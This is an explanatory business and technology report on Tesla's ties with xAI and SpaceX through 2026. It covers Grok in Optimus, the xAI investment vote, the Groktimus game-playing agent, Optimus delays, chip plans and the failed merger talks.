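On 3 September Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, posted a video of himself with a gold-coloured Optimus, which Futurism timed at 52 seconds. He asks what the robot is doing, and it replies that it is "just chilling, ready to help". When he asks where he can get a Coke, it answers haltingly after a few seconds that it has no real-time information but can take him to the kitchen to look. It then stands still until it gets further prompts. Somebody off camera asks for more room because the robot is "kind of paranoid about space". Optimus sets off slowly, and the video ends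 before it reaches the kitchen.

heise's *Tesla Optimus 2.5 humanoid robot* found the walk bumpier than in earlier versions and suspected that the lifelike hands might be dummies. Benioff called the robot a "productivity game changer".

The clip shows Grok holding a conversation. A voice assistant turns speech into text, writes a reply and reads it out, and a delay of a few seconds is only annoying. Balance and grasping need new motor commands many times a second, so they require a fast controller on the robot. A language model could still choose a goal, such as walking to the kitchen, and leave the movement to other networks. The video does not show that Grok did this, since a person might have started the walk. Musk's reply to fans on X was also about speech. They asked whether the third version of Optimus would be able to talk using Grok, and he replied that it "already does", according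 to Teslarati's *Elon Musk confirms Tesla Optimus V3 already uses Grok voice AI*.

### The vote on xAI

Musk wrote in July 2025 that Tesla would have invested in xAI long ago if it had been up to him, and that shareholders would vote on an investment. Stephen Hawk, a Florida shareholder with $2,000 of stock, submitted the proposal on the ballot. It asked the board to authorise an investment of whatever size and form the board thought appropriate. In his supporting statement, quoted in *Tesla shareholders to vote on investing in Musk’s AI startup xAI*, Hawk argued that Grok in Tesla's cars already showed the benefits of working with xAI, and that a stake would "secure access to advanced AI capabilities" for FSD and robotics.

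Electrek (2025) noted that the board opposed every other shareholder proposal but took no position on this one. Glass Lewis, an adviser whose recommendations many large funds consult, opposed the proposal, arguing that shareholders should not decide such a matter.

At the annual meeting on 6 November, 1.06 billion votes were for the proposal and 916.3 million against, with more than 473 million abstentions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Shareholders Didn’t Approve of Investment in Musk’s xAI* (2025). Leaving out the abstentions, support was

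1,060 ÷ (1,060 + 916.3) ≈ 53.6%.

Tesla's bylaws count abstentions as votes against, which lowered support to 43.3%, so the proposal failed. No other item had even half as many abstentions. Stock News' *Tesla (TSLA.US) Shareholders Reject Proposal to Invest in xAI* (2025) reported that the vote was only advisory and that Tesla's general counsel, Brandon Ehrhart, said the board would consider the level of support before deciding what to do.

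At the same meeting, shareholders approved a pay award of up to 423.7 million more shares for Musk, who gains the votes as he earns the shares. One of the award's twelve operational goals is delivering a million robots. The award could bring him much closer to the voting power he had demanded in 2024 for keeping AI at Tesla, while leaving him free to run xAI.

### The $2 billion and SpaceX

On 16 January 2026 Tesla agreed to buy about $2 billion of xAI's preferred shares. It told investors about the deal on 28 January and said the terms matched those for other buyers in the same funding round. According to Tesla North's *Tesla Q4 Earnings* (2026), the companies also signed a framework agreement to evaluate future AI collaborations. Digital Optimus, their joint software for operating a computer, followed in March.

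On the January earnings call, Tesla's finance chief described the investment as part of Master Plan Part IV, the strategy that puts Optimus at the centre of the company's future. Musk cited Grok as an example of how xAI's technology helps Tesla's products, Teslarati reported. But Tesla had put Grok in its cars without owning any of xAI, so his example shows that the collaboration was useful but doesn't show that it required a stake. The case for buying shares therefore depends on their value as an investment or on access that xAI would otherwise have refused, and an agreement to evaluate collaborations promises little such access. Electrek's *Tesla invests $2 billion in Elon Musk’s xAI cash furnace* objected that Tesla was funding a company that its own shareholders were suing Musk for founding. At the $1 billion a month that xAI was reportedly spending in mid-2025, Tesla's money would last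 about two months. Tesla could easily afford the investment, with $44.1 billion in cash and investments.

In an amended annual report, Tesla disclosed that it had received $430.1 million from xAI in 2025, mostly for Megapacks, its large power-supply batteries. Tesla spent about $4.0 million under its agreements with xAI, so it was not yet paying for a large licence of the kind reported in 2024. Tesla's rules require the board's audit committee to approve deals in which a director has a material interest, and to consider whether an unrelated company would have offered terms at least as good.

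SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February, before Tesla had completed its purchase of xAI shares. The merger turned Tesla's right to xAI preferred shares into a right to ordinary Class A shares in SpaceX, and Tesla completed the $2 billion investment on 12 March. If a company fails, preferred shareholders are usually paid before ordinary shareholders. Tesla's shareholders had voted on a stake in an AI developer, but Tesla now owned a stake, estimated by Teslarati (2026) at less than 1%, in a company that also launches rockets and sells satellite internet. SpaceX later went public, and by early August its stock had fallen by roughly half from its peak, Fortune (2026) reported. Tesla had bought before the listing, so the fall does not necessarily mean that Tesla lost money.

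## March to December 2026: Groktimus, new chips and the failed SpaceX merger

Musk announced Digital Optimus in March 2026, the same month Tesla's investment in xAI became a stake in SpaceX. Tesla and xAI are developing it together. It is software, not a robot, and it monitors a computer screen and operates the mouse and keyboard. Musk has also called it Macrohard, a joke about Microsoft's name. Grok helps choose the actions in Digital Optimus, whereas it only supplied the conversation in Benioff's video of the Optimus robot.

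### One decision, two networks

Most agents that operate computers, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's, take a screenshot, reason about it, act, and then take another screenshot. The Chinese technology writer henry (2026) writes in *刚刚，马斯克AI拿“FSD”直播打《暗黑4》，自动驾驶变自动代打！* that this is fine for filling in a form, but that in a fast action game the character would die before the model finished processing the screenshot.

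Digital Optimus splits the work between two networks. A small, fast one takes in the last five seconds of screen video and puts out mouse movements, clicks and key presses. A larger Grok model, the "master conductor/navigator", handles strategy. If *h* is what Grok knows about the game so far, *g* is its current plan and *v* is the video, then

*g* = Grok(*h*), *aₜ* = f(*v* from *t* − 5 seconds to *t*, *g*),

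where *aₜ* is the next action. Grok updates *g* occasionally, while the fast network f produces actions continuously. Suppose the software is playing Diablo IV, a game about killing monsters, and a large monster charges at its character.

1. Grok has already decided which quest to pursue and which of the character's skills to rely on.
2. The fast network's five seconds of video show where the monster is, how quickly it is closing in, and whether the character's last attack did anything.
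3. The fast network moves the pointer to one side and presses the key for a dodge.
4. The game draws the result, the new frames enter the five-second window, and the fast network acts again. Grok plays no part in this loop.
5. When the monster is dead and the quest complete, Grok changes the plan, for instance to going back to town for the reward.

Five seconds is long enough to judge movement but far too short to keep track of the task, so the fast network needs a plan from somewhere else. The companies do not make clear in their description whether the plan reaches it as text or in some other form.

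The split also avoids the problem Musk raised in 2024, that xAI's models could not possibly run on a car's computer, because only the fast network has to run on board. In November Musk said the system had played Diablo on AI4, the chip in Tesla's current cars. The Grok half presumably runs in a data centre. If a robot built this way lost its connection, it would still react quickly but would get no new plans.

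### The Diablo stream

Until December, Musk's statements were the only public evidence of what Digital Optimus could do. On 13 October he wrote that it could get about halfway through Diablo's campaign by watching the screen, was good at the shooting game Counter-Strike and was learning League of Legends. He shared no video or scores, as BriefTea's *Tesla's Optimus AI plays Counter-Strike and Diablo by watching, says Musk* noted. A Tesla job advert described the purpose as building agents that browse the web and use professional software. In November Musk said the system had reached Torment II, one of Diablo's higher difficulty levels.

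At the start of December, an X account called SpaceX Super Intelligence livestreamed the software playing Diablo IV under the name Groktimus. (Both companies had recently renamed their AI teams "Super Intelligence".) The software's level-41 character fought alongside three human players, used its skills, completed a quest objective and went back to town to collect the reward. The audience reached about 400,000, henry reported.

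Elluswamy said on X that Groktimus uses the same technology as FSD and Optimus to control a computer end to end. It receives streaming video and produces mouse and keyboard actions. It does not read the game's memory or use any special interface to the game, so it has the same information as a human player.

A panel beside the game showed the inputs as they arrived, such as the R key, the right mouse button and a pointer position of (959, 317). Sceptics objected that this proved only that inputs had reached the game, since a script or a person could have sent them. Some Korean viewers thought they had seen a human briefly take over. The South Korean newspaper article *머스크, 게임하는 AI '그록티머스' 라이브 공개…테슬라·스페이스X AI 통합 가속* (함, 2026) reported that foreign media were calling for verification and linking the demonstration to the merger talks then under way.

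The objection is correct, although nobody has produced evidence of a trick. Musk had warned two days or so beforehand that the stream might be embarrassing, and the play it showed was fairly modest. The difficulty was Hard, well below Torment II, and the three human players may have done much of the killing. Tesla could easily settle the matter by letting outsiders run Groktimus on their own computers, in a game they choose, and compare its inputs with its logs.

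### From the keyboard to the hand

If Groktimus did everything the companies said, the stream would be decent evidence that Tesla's method extends beyond cars, since spotting a charging monster is much the same problem as spotting a pedestrian who steps into the road. It would also show a fast network and a slow planner working together, which a robot probably needs.

It would provide very little evidence about how well a robot can use its hands. A mouse click works the same way every time and needs no particular force, and nothing slips or wears out a finger. A game character can also come back after dying, while a robot that breaks a glass can't undo the damage.

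Groktimus and Optimus also differ in their training data, and this difference matters more for Tesla's claim about shared AI. A computer can easily record the screen and the player's inputs together, so Groktimus should perform well if end-to-end training works wherever recordings are plentiful, but recordings for Optimus are scarce.

Musk plans to move the skill into the physical robot. henry reports that Musk expects Optimus to sit at a computer and play the games itself in 2027. That would be a harder test, because the robot would have to see the screen through its own cameras and find the right keys with its fingers, though the work would still be physically lighter than lifting parts in a factory.

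### Optimus slips to late 2027

On Tesla's earnings call on 21 October, Musk said deliveries of Optimus to outside customers would start around the end of 2027. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Musk named the hands, durability and the AI as obstacles.

A Tesla engineer said on the call that the hand was among the hardest parts of the hardware and that doubts remained about the reliability of the robot's custom gears. Musk agreed about the hand. The fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects but survive constant wear, and the robot's skin can't heal. Tesla also has to make sure the whole robot doesn't wear out after a month of use.

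As for the AI, Musk said that Tesla was still working through problems with the architecture. He also acknowledged the shortage of data. Tesla has no fleet of robots to learn from, so it plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 of them and have them practise tasks in an "Optimus Academy". If 20,000 robots practised around the clock, they would collect

20,000 × 24 = 480,000 hours a day,

or about 11% of the 4.4 million hours that Tesla's cars drive. That is a lot of data for robotics. But a driver shows the network the right answer, while a robot practising alone has to find it by trial and error. The obstacles also make each other worse, since robots that break down after a month are poor students.

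Tesla had begun early production in Fremont, California, on the site of its former Model S and Model X lines. Most of the equipment for a million robots a year was in place, but the design was still changing, so Musk expected to need at least a year to reach that rate, about 20,000 a week. He dismissed many rivals' demonstrations as scripted routines and promised a video, within a month or two, of Optimus doing tasks nobody had programmed in advance. He also claimed that no competitor was close, but Lambert thought the Chinese car maker XPeng and Hyundai's Boston Dynamics were at least as far along.

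Musk said more about Optimus at the shareholder meeting in Texas on 3 December. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) reports that he expected Tesla to be making "a very useful robot" at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027. Optimus currently brings in no revenue, but he said it could reach people's homes in roughly a year and might eventually bring in 80% of Tesla's revenue. When a shareholder asked where the many millions of precision gears would come from, he answered that Tesla was inventing new ways to make them.

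The date for homes seems inconsistent with the October call. On that call, Musk said the first outside customers would be companies with dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock industrial jobs, and that they would get their robots at the end of 2027. Homes are more varied than factories and have children in them, so one would expect robots to reach them well after that.

### Dojo 3, AI5 and Terafab

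Tesla also needs a new chip for the robot. In January 2026 Musk revived Dojo as Dojo 3, this time based on the chips for the cars and robots. TeslaMagz's *Tesla to restart Dojo3 after progress on AI5 chip* reports that he linked the restart to progress on the AI5 chip, whose design he called "almost done", and used the announcement to recruit engineers.

AI5 is supposed to have up to ten times the computing performance of AI4. Tesla planned two versions that behave identically, one made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the other by Samsung. Using two suppliers reduces the risk of a shortage, but engineers have to adapt the design to two manufacturing processes.

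At the December meeting, Musk said the existing suppliers could not make enough chips to scale Optimus. Tesla therefore plans to build a chip factory in Texas, called Terafab, but gave no full schedule or cost.

| Step | Tesla's target |
|---|---|
| AI5 in Optimus | around April 2027 |
| AI5 in volume production | around the second quarter of 2027 |
| Terafab: commissioning of machinery | first half of 2027 |
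| Optimus useful and made at scale | around the fourth quarter of 2027 |
| Optimus deliveries to outside customers | around the end of 2027 |
| Terafab in volume production | late 2028 |

Even if Tesla meets every date, Terafab will start volume production about a year after Optimus is supposed to be at scale, so the first large batches of robots will depend on the suppliers that Musk considers inadequate. The schedule for AI5 has no slack, because Tesla wants it in the robot at about the time volume production begins.

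### Training capacity and spending

Tesla still relied on its Nvidia cluster, Cortex, for training. In spring 2026 it told shareholders that the original cluster had grown to more than 100,000 H100 equivalents and that a second, Cortex 2, had an installed capacity of more than 130,000, according to Converge Digest's *tesla activates cortex 2 data center at gigatexas*. Cortex 2 was already running training jobs but was still in an "early ramp", so some of its capacity may not have been in use. The combined capacity was about 230,000, nearly three and a half times the 67,000 of mid-2025. Tesla described Dojo 3 as a way to lower training costs over time.

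Tesla's capital spending was $2.49 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026). For the second quarter Tesla (2026) reported $5.79 billion, more than twice as much. The third-quarter figure was $4.73 billion, well short of the $7.5 billion or so that analysts had expected, as 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, reported. Nine months of spending therefore came to

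2.49 + 5.79 + 4.73 ≈ $13.0 billion.

In October Tesla lowered its 2026 capital spending forecast from over $25 billion to over $20 billion. Lambert (2026) found the change in Tesla's quarterly filing and reported it in *Tesla (TSLA) quietly cuts 2026 capex guidance to $20B*. To reach even the lower figure, Tesla would have to spend about $7 billion in the last quarter, more than in any of the previous three.

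Tesla's *Form 10-Q* (2026) puts the company's property, plant and equipment at $50.6 billion at the end of September, about $10 billion more than at the start of the year. Research and development spending rose 69% in the third quarter, to $2.76 billion. These totals include car factories and much else, so they show the general direction of spending but not how much went to training or the robot. Operating profit fell 56% in the same quarter, to $718 million, but Tesla could still afford the spending, with $45.4 billion in cash and short-term investments.

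### The merger talks

Shareholders had complained since 2024 that Musk was dividing his AI work between two companies with different owners. A merger of Tesla and SpaceX would have ended that conflict, because the same shareholders would have owned all of the work. But the two sides first had to agree on what each company was worth, and they had opposing interests in the valuation.

While Musk was reportedly still discussing the SpaceX merger with close colleagues, Gary Black, who manages The Future Fund, estimated that a deal could dilute Tesla's shareholders by 28%, Teslarati reported. Black expected SpaceX to pay with new shares, which would be priced higher relative to earnings than Tesla's, so Tesla's shareholders would have swapped their stock for a smaller claim on profits. He said the institutional investors he knew hated the combination because they prefer companies that do one thing.

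By October each company had a special committee of directors to negotiate. Musk said that month that he thought a merger was "a good idea", but that "because I'm a conflicted party, I can't actually be in the discussions" (quoted in Berkowitz (2026), *Tesla, SpaceX won't merge after failing to agree to terms*). He was right to stay out of the negotiations, but the committees still knew that he wanted a merger, as he had just said so in public.

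Robyn Denholm, who chairs Tesla's board, led its committee. She already chaired the board in 2024, when shareholders sued the directors for letting Musk build xAI. Tesla had listed its directors, their pay and its dealings with related companies in April, in its *Amendment No. 1 to Annual Report on Form 10-K/A*. Companies usually put this information in the proxy statement that shareholders receive before they vote, but Tesla did not hold its annual meeting until December.

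At that meeting, shareholders re-elected Denholm, Musk and JB Straubel as directors and backed executive pay in an advisory vote. Denholm said the committee was "making progress" on the merger but had "not yet reached an agreement" and could not guarantee one. She said the meeting would not discuss the subject further. CNBC, citing unnamed sources, reported that a deal was expected by Christmas.

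Four days later, on 7 December, both companies disclosed that the talks were over. Tesla said in its filing that the committees could not agree on terms, including valuation. SpaceX gave "price and other terms" as the reason and said it would continue with its "stand-alone strategy and mission". Inquisitr's *Tesla shares fall 8.7% as Elon Musk's SpaceX merger talks end* (2026) reported that both committees dissolved.

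Neither company published the prices they had discussed, but the stock market gives an idea of the problem. At the previous Friday's close SpaceX was worth about $1.79 trillion and Tesla nearly $1.62 trillion, or about $410 for each of its 3.95 billion shares. The analyst Dan Ives thought Tesla's side needed more than $475 a share. That would value Tesla at

475 × 3.95 billion ≈ $1.88 trillion.

If SpaceX had paid entirely in shares at its market price, Tesla's shareholders would have owned about 47.5% of the merged company at Tesla's market value, and about 51% at Ives's price. So the negotiations over price may also have decided which company's shareholders would have held the majority.

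Tesla's stock opened more than 12% lower that Monday, and SpaceX's fell 2.6%. Investors evidently did not generally share Black's worry about dilution by then, or they would have welcomed the news. Many had probably bought Tesla shares hoping for a premium. Berkowitz cautioned that Musk controls both companies and that the announcement might be a negotiating move. Ives also thought a deal could still happen, although the companies would now have to appoint new committees.

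The companies' joint work did not depend on the merger. Tesla still owns its SpaceX shares, and its cars still use Grok, including the Cybercab, its two-seat robotaxi. Groktimus is a product of both companies' AI teams. On its July earnings call, Tesla also named Terafab and AI chips as areas of close cooperation with SpaceX, according to StatementDog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Because the companies remain separate, it matters much more who pays for Groktimus and who owns the result than it would have after a merger, and such deals still have to go through Tesla's audit committee.
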